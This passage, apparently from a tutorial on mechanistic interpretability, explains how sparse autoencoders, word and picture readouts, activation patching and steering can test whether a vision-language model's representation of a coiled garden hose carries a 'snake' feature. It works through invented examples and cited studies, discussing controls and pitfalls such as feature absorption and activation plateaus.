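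The sparsifying step in a *top-k* SAE instead keeps the *k* largest results and sets the rest to zero. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a top-k SAE with 3,072 entries on CLIP's image encoder. In one version of the encoder, 64 of those entries were active for each image.

We can call an entry with its coefficient a *dictionary feature*, to distinguish it from the features that the network encodes. The two kinds of feature match exactly in the invented network from the first section if the reading directions are (1, 0, −0.75) for "coiled", (0, 1, 0) for "hose" and (0, 0, 1.25) for "snake". The hose's state (2, 3, 0) then gives coefficients of 2, 3 and 0, so the SAE avoids the hose's false snake reading of 1.2. The snake's state (3.8, 0, 2.4) gives 2, 0 and 3.

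Real dictionaries are less complete. The largest one in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had about 34 million entries, but roughly 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 were active per token. The states rebuilt from the active entries accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the real states, so the list could miss up to 35% of it, including a weak "snake" feature.

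### Comparing a hose with snakes

To test the hose with an SAE, a researcher first runs the SAE on photographs of snakes and on control photographs without hoses, including coiled ropes and other animals. A dictionary feature counts as a snake feature if it is active on, say, at least half of the snakes and at most 1% of the controls. The researcher should check the chosen features on a second set of snakes, because some of the thousands of features tested will pass by luck. The researcher then records which snake features are active on coiled hoses, how strong they are compared with their average on snakes, and whether they are weaker or absent when the same hoses lie straight.

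It is tempting to summarise the result in one overlap score, the number of active features that two pictures share divided by the number active in either. Some invented lists show the problem:

| Photograph (invented) | Active dictionary features | Overlap with the snake | Snake features active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake on a lawn | lawn, daylight, coiled, scales, reptile, snake | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Hose on a lawn | lawn, daylight, coiled, hose, nozzle, green | 3/9 = 0.33 | 0 of 3 |
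| Hose in a garage | concrete, shelf, coiled, hose, nozzle, snake | 2/10 = 0.20 | 1 of 3 |

The hose on the lawn has the higher overlap because of the lawn and the light, although only the hose in the garage activates the "snake" feature. Chatzoudis and colleagues point out that an SAE learns to reconstruct states, so its active features can include background, texture and pose. Counting only the snake features keeps these from raising the overlap.

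That count needs a baseline too. Suppose there are ten snake features and the SAE activates 64 of its 3,072 features on each picture. If the 64 were drawn at random, at least one of the ten would be active on 19% of pictures. The straight hoses give a more realistic baseline, because some features are active much more often than others.

In a top-*k* SAE, whether a weak feature is listed as active also depends on the rest of the picture. A snake feature might have the same score for a hose on a bare floor and a hose in a cluttered garden, but rank 60th in the first picture and 70th in the second. A cutoff between those ranks would list it only for the first. Comparing the scores before the cut solves this.

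The SAE also has to reconstruct the model's states well for the pictures being studied, because a list of active features means little when the reconstruction is poor. Chatzoudis and colleagues measured the fraction of variation that the reconstructed states fail to explain, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average state. A single SAE they trained on three image sets scored about 0.21 on one set but about 1.93 on photographs of birds, even though its training data included such photographs.

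### How specific a dictionary feature is

Researchers usually name a dictionary feature after the inputs that activate it most. The name is informative only if the feature has high *specificity*, meaning that the named thing is reliably present whenever the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues measured this for four features, using about 1,000 activations of each. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well the feature's description fitted the text, giving 0 if the description was irrelevant, 1 if it was vaguely related, 2 if it was loosely related to the text at that point, and 3 if the feature cleanly identified the text.

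One of the four features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, and the ratings for strong activations were high. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Its weaker activations were less specific and included other San Francisco landmarks, tourist attractions, monuments and similar bridges. (Templeton and colleagues had chosen features that were easy to interpret, so most others are probably less specific.)

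A similar bridge is to the Golden Gate Bridge roughly what a hose is to a snake, so weak responses to lookalikes are to be expected. What causes them is unclear. Templeton and colleagues suggest five possible reasons, which correspond fairly well to the explanations of a positive snake reading given earlier:

- The strength may express the model's confidence that the thing is present, as with a competing interpretation.
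- The feature may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas, as with associated knowledge.
- Directions that aren't at right angles may interfere with each other.
- The SAE may have failed to separate features cleanly, which would be an artefact of the instrument.
- The description may be slightly wrong. If the feature really stands for "large suspension bridge", a similar bridge simply shares it.

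A snake feature would probably be only weakly active on a picture of a hose, and weak activations are the hardest to interpret. Templeton and colleagues don't consider very weak ones especially meaningful, and they report that setting them to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. Before discarding them, a researcher can check what they usually indicate. If the feature averages 10 on snakes and is 1.5 on the hose, the researcher can look at all the pictures on which it is between 1 and 2. If these mostly show snakes in poor light, the 1.5 suggests that the model also represents the hose as a possible snake. If they mostly show pipes, roots and ropes, the feature is responding to winding tubes.

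### A feature for gulls

Chatzoudis and colleagues give an example from vision. They ran an SAE on photographs of 200 kinds of bird and counted how often one dictionary feature, number 511, was active on each:

| Bird | Photographs with feature 511 active |
|---|---|
| Western gull | 97% |
| Heermann's gull | 93% |
| Herring gull | 83% |
| Ivory gull | 77% |
| Mallard | 77% |
| Least tern | 77% |
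| Ring-billed gull | 70% |
| Horned puffin | 53% |
| White pelican | 40% |
| Warblers, buntings and hummingbirds | near 0% |

This feature hardly distinguishes herring gulls from western gulls, so it is better explained as a feature they share. When it is active on a herring gull, we shouldn't conclude that the herring gull's state contains "western gull".

The mallard is a duck, so if the feature means "gull", its activity is an error on most of the mallard photographs. But it was active on mallards as often as on ivory gulls, so "gull" may be a poor name for it. Chatzoudis and colleagues describe the birds in its strongest images as grey above and white below. That doesn't fit every species on the list either, since adult ivory gulls are white all over and Heermann's gulls are grey underneath. The feature might stand for water birds in general, or for the water in the background. Testing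 it on images of gulls pasted into a forest scene would help to tell which. The percentages also don't show how strongly the feature was active, and with about 30 photographs per species, the difference between 70% and 77% could easily be chance.

To show that a model's states for certain herring gulls carry a western gull feature, a report would need to find a dictionary feature that is active on those herring gulls, common on western gulls and rare on other gulls in general. For the same reason, a snake feature that is active on a hose is convincing evidence only if it is rare on eels, worms and coiled rope.

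### Features that split, disappear or are missing

A larger dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. This is known as *feature splitting*. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B had separate features for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and words beginning with a capital "L".

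Splitting can cause a false negative. If "snake" has split into "snake's head" and "coiled snake", a researcher who checks only the first will miss that a hose activates the second. Splitting can also cause a false positive if the "coiled snake" feature responds to anything coiled like a snake and got its name only because its strongest examples are snakes. Chanin and colleagues detect splits by training a probe on the best dictionary feature and then on the best two. A clear improvement suggests that the second feature carries part of the same concept.

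*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found that one of Gemma's dictionary features was active on most words beginning with "s" but not on "short", although a probe could read the first letter from the state and the model could spell the word. A separate feature for "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as strong. Removing it greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, while removing everything except its "starts with S" component had no significant effect.

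The penalty on coefficients causes absorption whenever one feature always occurs with another. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features at right angles to each other. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When the second occurred only with the first, the SAE merged the first feature's direction into the second entry and stopped activating the first entry whenever both features were present.

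Absorption could therefore hide the resemblance between hoses and snakes if that resemblance is very regular. Suppose every straight hose in the invented network has 3 units of "hose" and 1 of "snake", so its state is (0.6, 3, 0.8). Two separate dictionary features with directions of length 1 would add 3 + 1 = 4 to the penalty, before multiplying by λ. A single merged feature would add only the length of the state, √10, or about 3.16, and would rebuild the state equally well. Training would favour the merged feature, which a researcher would call "hose", and the snake feature would be inactive on all of these hoses, giving a false negative.

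The merged direction has a cosine of 0.32 with "snake", which hints at the problem. But the network's own "hose" direction could have the same cosine with "snake", as in the previous section. If the amounts of "hose" and "snake" are always in the same proportion, it is impossible to tell from the states whether they contain both features or only a "hose" feature whose direction overlaps with "snake". Separating the two cases requires photographs in which the proportion varies.

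Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly fires in its place. They also found that SAEs with few active features per token tended to miss many true cases but give few false alarms, while SAEs with many active features did the opposite. An SAE's sparsity therefore affects whether a list of active features is more likely to omit a feature that applies to the input or include one that doesn't.

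The dictionary sometimes has no entry for a concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in their largest SAE. Coverage depended on how often a concept occurred in the training text. Roughly, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with a billion entries in use. A rare species of snake might have no entry, and its absence from the hose's list would then not be evidence that the hose's representation lacks it.

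### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Two SAEs can learn different dictionaries from the same data if their training starts from different random numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that different runs of an SAE with 131,000 entries, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the states but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

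The features that recur across runs seem to matter most. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that they carry most of the information needed for rebuilding the states and for the model's predictions. The unstable features have little effect individually and often respond to rare surface forms. Different runs still find the same small group of dimensions but divide it differently, so the unstable features aren't just noise. One run might divide a plane into "snake" and "rope", and another into "coiled animal" and "straight cord". The hose could then activate "snake" in the first dictionary and nothing with that name in the second. Instability can therefore produce a false positive or a false negative, depending on which run the researcher used.

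Two dictionary features with nearly the same direction may still be active on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features also have the same effect on the model's output. Li trained five sparse autoencoders for each of three combinations of layer, dictionary size and vision model, and paired features from different runs by direction. Li then removed one feature of a pair from the states at that layer, measured the change in the model's output, and repeated this with the other feature. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

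In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. None passed when the second SAE had random output directions or when Li shuffled the pairs. The 70% came from a dictionary with 3,072 entries. A dictionary with 6,144 entries at the same layer of the same model gave 41%, so smaller dictionaries may be more repeatable. Pairs with similar directions could also fail, as did 208 of the 512 pairs at one layer that had high cosines for both their reading and output directions.

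A researcher should therefore repeat the hose comparison with several SAEs and report how many give the same result. If the snake features differ between SAEs, it may be better to treat each SAE's group of related features as one small space and measure how much of the hose's state lies in it.

### Readouts in words

Several methods describe a state in words. A language model's last step scores every entry in its vocabulary as the possible next word, and the *logit lens* applies that step to a state from an earlier layer. Because earlier layers may encode things differently, the *tuned lens* first applies a linear map learned for each layer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) explain in *The Elephant in the Question* that the J-lens uses averaged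 derivatives of the model's computation to carry a state towards the final layer, and then scores the vocabulary in the same way. The result counts as positive if "snake" is one of the ten highest-scoring words at a hose's position, although overlap between the directions for different words could also cause this.

Other methods describe a state in whole sentences. *Patchscopes* inserts a state into a new prompt and lets a language model continue the text. *Latent Interpretation Tuning* (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about the states it receives. The model that produces the description is called the *verbaliser*, and it may be a copy of the model under study.

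The verbaliser may supply the association itself. If the hose's state encodes only "long", "coiled" and "green", the verbaliser could output "a snake" even though the first model never represented one, just as a person might guess a snake from those three words.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this objection on language models with about eight billion parameters. They first had the same model complete facts, such as a country's currency, from the original text, without access to the states. For Llama 3, this baseline was right 64% of the time on average, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes was right 38%. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the states. Answering from the reconstruction worked about as well as LIT on most of the tasks. A correct description may therefore show only that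 the state preserves the input.

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues taught a model facts about invented people that the verbaliser had never seen. LIT gave the right country for 72% of the people when the facts fitted common associations with their names, but for only 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. With invented names and invented attributes, both methods scored zero on all six kinds of question, although the model under study had learned the answers.

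In the reverse experiment, only the verbaliser learned the facts. The other model's states should not have contained them, but LIT still gave the "correct" answer in 12 to 45% of cases, depending on the question, and Patchscopes did so in 24 to 50%. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes had many attempts, but guesses would also come from the verbaliser and not from the states.

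A researcher can adapt these controls to the hose. The researcher can first give the verbaliser only a written description, such as "a long, green, coiled object on a lawn". If it mentions snakes as often as it does when given the state, the state has added nothing. As a stronger control, the researcher can teach the verbaliser about an invented animal that looks like a coil of blue rope. If the verbaliser then reports this animal in the state of a model that has never encountered the animal, its reports of snakes are doubtful too. To check whether the verbaliser misses features that are present, the researcher can teach only the model under study about the invented animal. If the verbaliser doesn't report the animal, the result is hard to interpret because the verbaliser may have no way to express the concept.

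### Readouts in pictures

Braun and colleagues use models that can both understand text and generate images. Their method, the V-LENS, takes the state at one word and inserts it into the request "a photo of a thing", in place of "thing". The model then draws the picture with its own image generator. States at different layers have different averages and spreads, so the V-LENS adjusts the state *h* before inserting it:

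*v* = *m*₂ + *s* × *D*(*h* − *m*₁) / |*D*(*h* − *m*₁)|

Here *m*₁ is the average state at the layer *h* comes from, and *m*₂ is the average state at the layer it goes to. *D* rescales each coordinate to its usual spread at the second layer, and *s* is the typical distance between a state at that layer and *m*₂.

One test question was "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" The models answered "Africa" without mentioning an elephant, but the state at "animal" produced a picture of one. For comparison, Braun and colleagues made drawings from the word alone. On questions of this kind, the state produced a picture of the unnamed object 33% of the time and the word alone did so 3% of the time, averaged over three models.

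They also used the same word in different contexts. In one test, two descriptions ended in "trunk", one describing an elephant and the other a tree. The four models got both pictures right for 2, 4, 6 and 8 of 30 pairs. Shuffling the intended labels showed that only the two higher scores were clearly better than chance. The models did much better on words with two meanings, such as "seal", getting 12.5 to 15 of 20 right when chance would give 6 to 8. It is apparently easier for a model to draw the right meaning of an ambiguous word than to draw an object that the text only describes.

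These controls show that the picture depends on the context stored in the state, and not just on the word. They don't show that the state already contained "elephant". It might have contained "largest" and "land animal", and the layers that processed the drawing request could have worked out the rest. In the same way, a generator that receives only "long, coiled and green" might draw a snake. A researcher could test this by asking for "a photo of a long, coiled, green thing" in words and counting the snakes. (Braun and colleagues examined states at text positions, so using the V-LENS on a photograph of a hose would also require showing that it works at image positions.)

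A picture without a snake is weak evidence that "snake" is absent from the state. Braun and colleagues tested the word "it" in 20 pairs of short texts such as "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it." Before any extra training, BAGEL and HunyuanImage-3.0 never drew the right object for both texts in a pair, and SenseNova-U1 did so for four pairs, although these models often correctly answered questions about what "it" meant. The three word-based lenses can also miss features that are present. In the questions about unnamed objects, they ranked the object among the ten most likely words at the end of its description in at most four questions per model, while the V-LENS drew it from the same position in at least two thirds of the questions.

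## Changing the state to test whether the feature is used

Probes and feature dictionaries only describe a state. To test whether the later layers use a snake feature, a researcher has to change the state while the model is running and see how the output changes.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* copies part of the internal state from one run of a model into another. Suppose we have two photographs of the same lawn, one with a coiled hose and one with a snake, and ask a VLM "What is lying on the grass?" about both. The test takes three runs:

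1. Run the model on the snake photograph, the *donor*, and save its states.
2. Run it on the hose photograph, the *recipient*, and record the output.
3. Run it on the hose photograph again, but replace the state at a chosen layer and position with the saved one. The later layers continue from the replaced state.

The output consists of *logits*, the scores that the model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. The *logit difference* is

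*D* = logit("snake") − logit("hose")

and the effect of the patch is *D*(patched) − *D*(recipient). Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide this effect by *D*(donor) − *D*(recipient), so that 0 means no effect and 1 means the same effect as exchanging the photographs. The *restoration probability* is the corresponding change in the probability of the donor's answer, *P*(patched) − *P*(recipient).

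For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that *D* is 6 for the snake photograph, −4 for the hose photograph and 1 after patching. Patching raises *D* by 5, which is 0.5 of the 10-point gap between the photographs. If "snake" and "hose" are the only possible answers, the probability of "snake" rises from 0.02 to 0.73, a restoration probability of 0.71. Raising *D* by another 5 would add only 0.27 to the probability, which is one reason Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference.

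Copying snake states into the hose run tests whether those states are sufficient to produce the answer "snake". Copying in the opposite direction, from the hose run into the snake run, tests whether the states being replaced were necessary for that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain this distinction in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

Suppose some of the states carry the snake's head and others carry its scales, and the model answers "snake" only if it finds both. Copying just the head or just the scales into the hose run has no effect, although replacing either one in the snake run changes the answer. If either one alone is enough, copying it into the hose run changes the answer, but replacing just one in the snake run has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows how this difference can mislead an automated search that copies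 parts one by one and leaves each in place. When the model needs two parts, the search finds only the one it tests last. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore combines the results from both directions.

Patching between the snake and the hose doesn't show whether the hose's own state carries "snake", because one direction brings in a snake from another picture and the other shows what the model loses without one. A more relevant test copies states from a coiled hose to the same hose laid straight. The researcher copies the states at all image positions, because the two hoses cover different patches, and measures logit("snake") − logit("rabbit"). If this difference rises, something in the coiled hose's states makes "snake" more likely relative to "rabbit", an animal that doesn't look like a hose. The cause may only be the coiling, so the researcher needs to repeat the test with a coil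 of flat ribbon.

### Swapped images instead of noise

Early patching studies often made the second input by adding random noise to the first. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a related input, such as "The Colosseum is in" for "The Eiffel Tower is in", using 145 pairs of factual prompts and the language model GPT-2 XL. With noise, the patching effects had a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the highest effect with swapped prompts. The swapped prompts produced no obvious peak there. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it doesn't normally reach and so disrupts its usual mechanisms. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports a similar objection to replacing states with zeros or averages.

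In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) extended swapping to images. Their method, NOTICE, pairs photographs that differ in one labelled property, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. Other pairs differ in the state of an object or the emotion on a face. They asked two models, BLIP and LLaVA-1.5, to choose between two answers, such as "happy" and "angry". They then patched the models' internal states at text positions, including the word for the correct answer.

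Patching with paired images indicated that the early and middle layers were important, whereas patching with noise indicated only the last. Golovanevsky and colleagues then patched single *attention heads*, the parallel units within a layer that move information between positions. In BLIP, three heads had unusually large effects across all the tasks. One linked a word to the image patches showing the object, another mostly directed attention away from the object, and the third reduced attention to uninformative patches that would otherwise receive a lot of it. In LLaVA, the heads that mattered for both images and text only reduced attention to such patches.

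The patching effects are causal evidence that these heads matter, but the descriptions of what they do come from inspecting attention maps. The pairs also aren't strict minimal pairs, since their backgrounds can vary. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that image encoders are robust to small differences of this kind. That may be good enough for puppies and goats, but a weak snake feature in a hose is a much smaller effect, so the lawn should be the same in both photographs. (A later section covers patching of recoloured objects, where the two images can be closer.)

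### Removing, adding and exchanging directions

Patching a whole state changes every feature that differs between the two inputs. To change a single feature, a researcher can edit the state along that feature's direction. If *v* is a direction of length 1, *removal* subtracts the part of the state that lies along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

*Steering*, in its simplest form, adds a chosen amount α of the direction:

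*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

An *exchange* removes the part along concept A, with direction *a*, and re-inserts the same amount along concept B, with direction *b*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *a*)*a* + (*h* · *a*)*b*

The invented network from the first section, where the hose's state was (2, 3, 0), shows what each of these does:

| Change to the hose's state (invented) | New state | Coiled | Hose | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
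| None | (2, 3, 0) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Remove the snake direction | (1.28, 3, −0.96) | 2 | 3 | −1.2 |
| Add 3 units of "snake" | (3.8, 3, 2.4) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Exchange "hose" for "snake" | (3.8, 0, 2.4) | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The exchange leaves the coiling unchanged, so it produces exactly the state of the coiled snake. Steering produces a state that represents both a hose and a snake, which the model may rarely have encountered.

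Removing the hose's false "snake" reading of 1.2 leaves a state with −1.2 units of "snake". If a later layer passes the amount of "snake" on to the logit for "snake", the logit falls, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the hose's state had carried the feature. Subtracting only the amount given by the reading direction (0, 0, 1.25) would avoid this, because that amount is 0. In a real network both directions are estimates, so the researcher should also try the removal on the coil of ribbon. If the logit falls just as much, coiling is the more likely explanation.

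An experiment with text suggests that patching can amount to an exchange. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, patched between paired sentences in three language models. One sentence stated that a linguist will see the student, and the other that an actor will. Each continued with "the student will be seen by the", so the model had to supply the right person. Patching worked at the position of "linguist" or "actor" in the early layers and at the last position in the late layers. A researcher who patches the right layer at the wrong position could therefore find no effect.

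Zhang and McCoy then tried to predict the patched states with a formula. They represented each word by a vector *f*, and its role in the sentence, such as subject, by a vector *r*. The *tensor product* *f* ⊗ *r* multiplies every coordinate of one by every coordinate of the other, so "actor" as subject differs from "actor" as object. If a state is a linear function of the sum of these products, everything that the two sentences share cancels, which leaves

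*h*(linguist) − *h*(actor) = *W*((*f*(linguist) − *f*(actor)) ⊗ *r*(subject))

where *W* is a matrix that they estimated for each layer. They used this difference to compute one sentence's state from the other's, without running the model on both. Across layers and positions, the effects of these computed patches correlated with those of ordinary patches at above 0.999 in all three models. So taking out one word's contribution and putting in another's had almost the same effect as copying the whole state. But the sentences followed a fixed template and differed in one word, whereas a hose and a snake differ in many respects at once.

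### Controls

An intervention can change the answer merely by damaging the state. The logit difference makes this easy to miss, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn. A model that is confident of "hose" gives it a high logit, so almost any damage lowers that logit and raises *D*, even if "snake" has not become more likely. A researcher should therefore report the two logits separately and also run these controls:

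- Random directions of equal size show how much any change of that size alters the output. They should resemble the differences between real states, because language models can be much less sensitive to directions drawn uniformly from the whole space. One solution is to average the differences between 30 random pairs of photographs and give the result the same length as the snake change.
- Unrelated donors show whether the content of the donor matters. If states from a photograph of a teapot raise the logit for "snake" as much as states from a snake do, the effect has little to do with snakes.
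- An untouched object shows whether the change is specific. With a red bucket beside the hose, the model should describe the bucket the same way before and after the intervention.

These controls can rule out general damage, but they don't establish what the direction represents, because a direction for "coiled animal" could pass all of them.

### Steering with visual concepts

In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) steered six VLMs from the Qwen, LLaVA and Gemma families. For objects, they took the model's states at the last position of the prompt and averaged the difference over 100 pairs of pictures, one with the object and one with it edited out. They then added this vector to the states for other pictures, one layer at a time, and had GPT-4o judge whether the concept appeared in the resulting description.

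At the best layer, steering towards an object succeeded between 39.5% and 64.7% of the time, depending on the model. The average across the six models was 58.7%, compared with 75.4% for emotions and 25.3% for abstract concepts such as justice. The effects for objects were concentrated in a few layers, so a test at a single layer could easily miss them. Adding the full vector worked better than adding a tenth of it, but adding five times the vector made the success rate collapse in the last layers.

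Deng and colleagues also checked whether injecting a vector has the same effect as a real object. They measured how much the logit for the object's name rose when the object was in the picture, and how much it rose when they injected the vector into a picture without the object. The ratio of the second rise to the first was between 0.88 and 0.98 for objects, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is good evidence that the vectors affect the output much as real objects do. However, the vectors come from the last position, so they describe the state from which the model forms its answer. A snake vector made this way might not work at the image patches showing a hose.

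### Does successful steering show what was there before?

It is tempting to argue as follows:

1. Adding the snake direction to the hose's state makes the model answer "snake".
2. The addition could have this effect only if the state already carried "snake".
3. Therefore the hose's state carried "snake".

Premise 2 is false, because the intervention may have put the feature there. In the invented network, the researcher added all 3 units of "snake" in the steered state. Deng and colleagues used pictures without the object, and injecting the vector still raised the logit for the object's name nearly as much as the real object did. If steering towards "snake" works on an empty lawn, its success on a hose is not evidence that the model's representation of the hose already carried the feature.

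The amount of steering needed may be more informative. Suppose the answer changes to "snake" after 1.8 units for the coiled hose but only after 3 units for the straight one. The model was apparently closer to calling the coiled hose a snake, but it might just have been less sure of "hose" when the hose was coiled. In that case, steering the coiled hose towards "rabbit" should also take less steering than usual. Coiling could also lower the amount needed because it overlaps with "snake", so this comparison needs the coil of ribbon too.

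### When removal changes nothing

If removing the snake direction leaves the model's answer unchanged, the hose's state may still have carried "snake". Concluding that it didn't assumes that a carried feature would have affected the answer, and that assumption can be wrong for several reasons.

The model may not need the feature for this question, for instance if it is about the colour of the hose. The effect may also be large enough to change the logits but too small to change the answer. Or the researcher may have removed the wrong direction, since a direction that works well for reading a feature may work poorly for changing it, as a later section shows for colours.

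Other parts of the network can also compensate for the removal of a feature. Heimersheim and Nanda describe *backup heads*, attention heads that are normally inactive but take over a task when a researcher disables the heads that usually perform it. In one study they cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so a head that normally adds 10 to the logit difference would seem to add only 3. To look for compensation, a researcher can remove "snake" at one layer and repeat the snake reading at later layers. If the feature has returned, the researcher can then remove it at all the later layers as well and see whether the output changes.

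Deng and colleagues report a different kind of compensation. When they subtracted an object's vector from the states, the models mentioned the object much less often, especially when the subtraction was in the deeper layers. This supports the view that the models use these vectors to name objects. However, the logit for the object's name increased. In the deeper layers it rose by about 14 to 18, which they report as a ratio of exponentials of 10⁶ to 10⁸. They suggest that the image still supplies evidence of the object, so the attention mechanism overcompensates for the missing vector by giving the image patches too much weight.

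They acknowledge that they inferred this mechanism from the models' behaviour, and the logits alone are weak evidence for it. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the ratio they use doesn't correct for such shifts. If the object's name had become a million times more likely relative to other words, the models should have mentioned it more often. The logits of other words may have risen even more, or the two measurements may reflect different points in the response. Comparing the logit for "snake" with that for "rabbit" after the same subtraction would help distinguish these possibilities.

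### Activation plateaus

Even without backup heads, a small change in a state may have almost no effect on the output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, took real states from an early layer of GPT-2 small and rotated them by increasing angles in random directions. The output barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started from a random vector instead, the output began to change immediately. An *activation plateau* is the region around a real state where changes have little effect.

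A possible explanation is that the network corrects errors by filtering out the small readings that interference produces, as the unit in the earlier example did when it subtracted 3 from the snake reading. A random change to a state mostly adds a little to many features at once, so the same filtering would remove most of it.

For the hose state (2, 3, 0), removing the snake direction subtracts a component of length 1.2 from a vector of length 3.6, which rotates the vector by about 19°. If the invented network had plateaus as wide as those in GPT-2, this would probably have little effect on the output, whether the component came from coiling or from a real but weak "snake" feature. An unchanged output therefore wouldn't show which was the source.

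The output can change abruptly at the edge of a plateau. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes gradually changing a model's state from the one produced by one prompt to the one produced by another. The output stayed nearly constant within large regions and changed at the boundary between them, and a path between two prompts typically crossed just one boundary. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025) also reports little change for most of the way between two inputs and then a sudden jump. Steering the representation of a hose towards "snake" could therefore have no visible effect at 1 or 2 units and a complete effect at 3. The result at 3 units wouldn't show what the "snake" feature does if the hose's representation naturally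 contains 0.5 units of it.

Edited states may also behave differently from natural ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that states built from dictionary features had less pronounced plateaus (regions where small changes to the state barely affect the output) than real states. A small amount of "snake" may therefore affect the output in an artificial state but not in the state of a real photograph.

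It is less certain whether plateaus can help identify features. In the GPT-2 experiments, changes towards other real states affected the output sooner than random changes did, which would make sense if real states differ mainly in a few features. But in a later note, Heimersheim questioned this result because his choice of baseline might explain much of it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used stricter controls on six language models. They estimated directions for concepts such as gender and wealth from pairs of prompts, for example "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated unrelated states towards one concept, towards another, or towards a mixture of the two, and recorded the smallest change that took the later states past a threshold. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the parts of this change along the two directions,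 each divided by the amount needed when changing that direction alone. They fitted the exponent *p* in

*x*₁^*p* + *x*₂^*p* = 1

If *p* is 2, a mixture reaches the threshold as easily as either direction alone. If *p* is above 2, a mixture needs a larger change, so the network is more sensitive to the separate directions. This would be expected if the network preserves features but suppresses diffuse interference.

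In Gemma-2-9B, the average *p* was 2.42 for the concept directions and 2.28 for directions from a sparse autoencoder. It was between 2.03 and 2.05 for three kinds of control, including averages of differences between unrelated texts. For the concept directions, *p* stayed above 2 in all six models. If two directions have equal thresholds, a *p* of 2.42 means an even mixture needs a change only about 6% larger than either direction alone. The true *p* may be higher, because imprecise estimates of the directions lower it. In a toy network with known features, *p* was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the test directions away from the features.

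Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus might not reflect error correction, but a general robustness that training produces or a tendency to pull unusual states back towards familiar ones. In preliminary work, they also found that directions with a high *p* don't always behave like features. A *p* above 2 for a snake direction would therefore be evidence that the direction is a real feature of the network, but it wouldn't prove this or show that a given hose activates the direction.

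To check for a plateau in the hose example, a researcher can set the snake component to a range of values, from that of a straight hose to that of a real snake, and plot the logit for "snake" at each. If the curve is flat around the coiled hose's value and rises only near the snake's, the model's output is insensitive to small amounts of "snake", so removing the component could have no effect even if the hose's state carried it. If the curve is already rising at the coiled hose's value, and there is no such rise for random directions of equal size or for the coil of ribbon, that is good evidence that the model uses the feature at the strength it has in the photograph of the hose.

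## Lookalikes: toys, faces in objects and images that resemble illusions

Researchers have collected many images of things that, like a garden hose, belong to one category but resemble another. These include toy animals, electrical outlets that look like faces, and drawings that look like famous optical illusions but contain no illusion. Some of their experiments examined the models' internal states. Others recorded only the models' answers, so drawing conclusions about internal states from them requires a further argument.

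### Real things and lookalikes in CLIP

In *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025) collected RoLA ("Real or LookAlike"), a dataset of about 1,200 images in 16 categories, including snakes. About 500 images show real members of the category. The other 700 show toys, sculptures, drawings and things that happen to look like a member.

The internal state in this experiment is CLIP's summary vector for an image, which has 512 coordinates in the version they used. For each category *k*, they computed

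*d*ₖ = mean state of the lookalikes − mean state of the real members.

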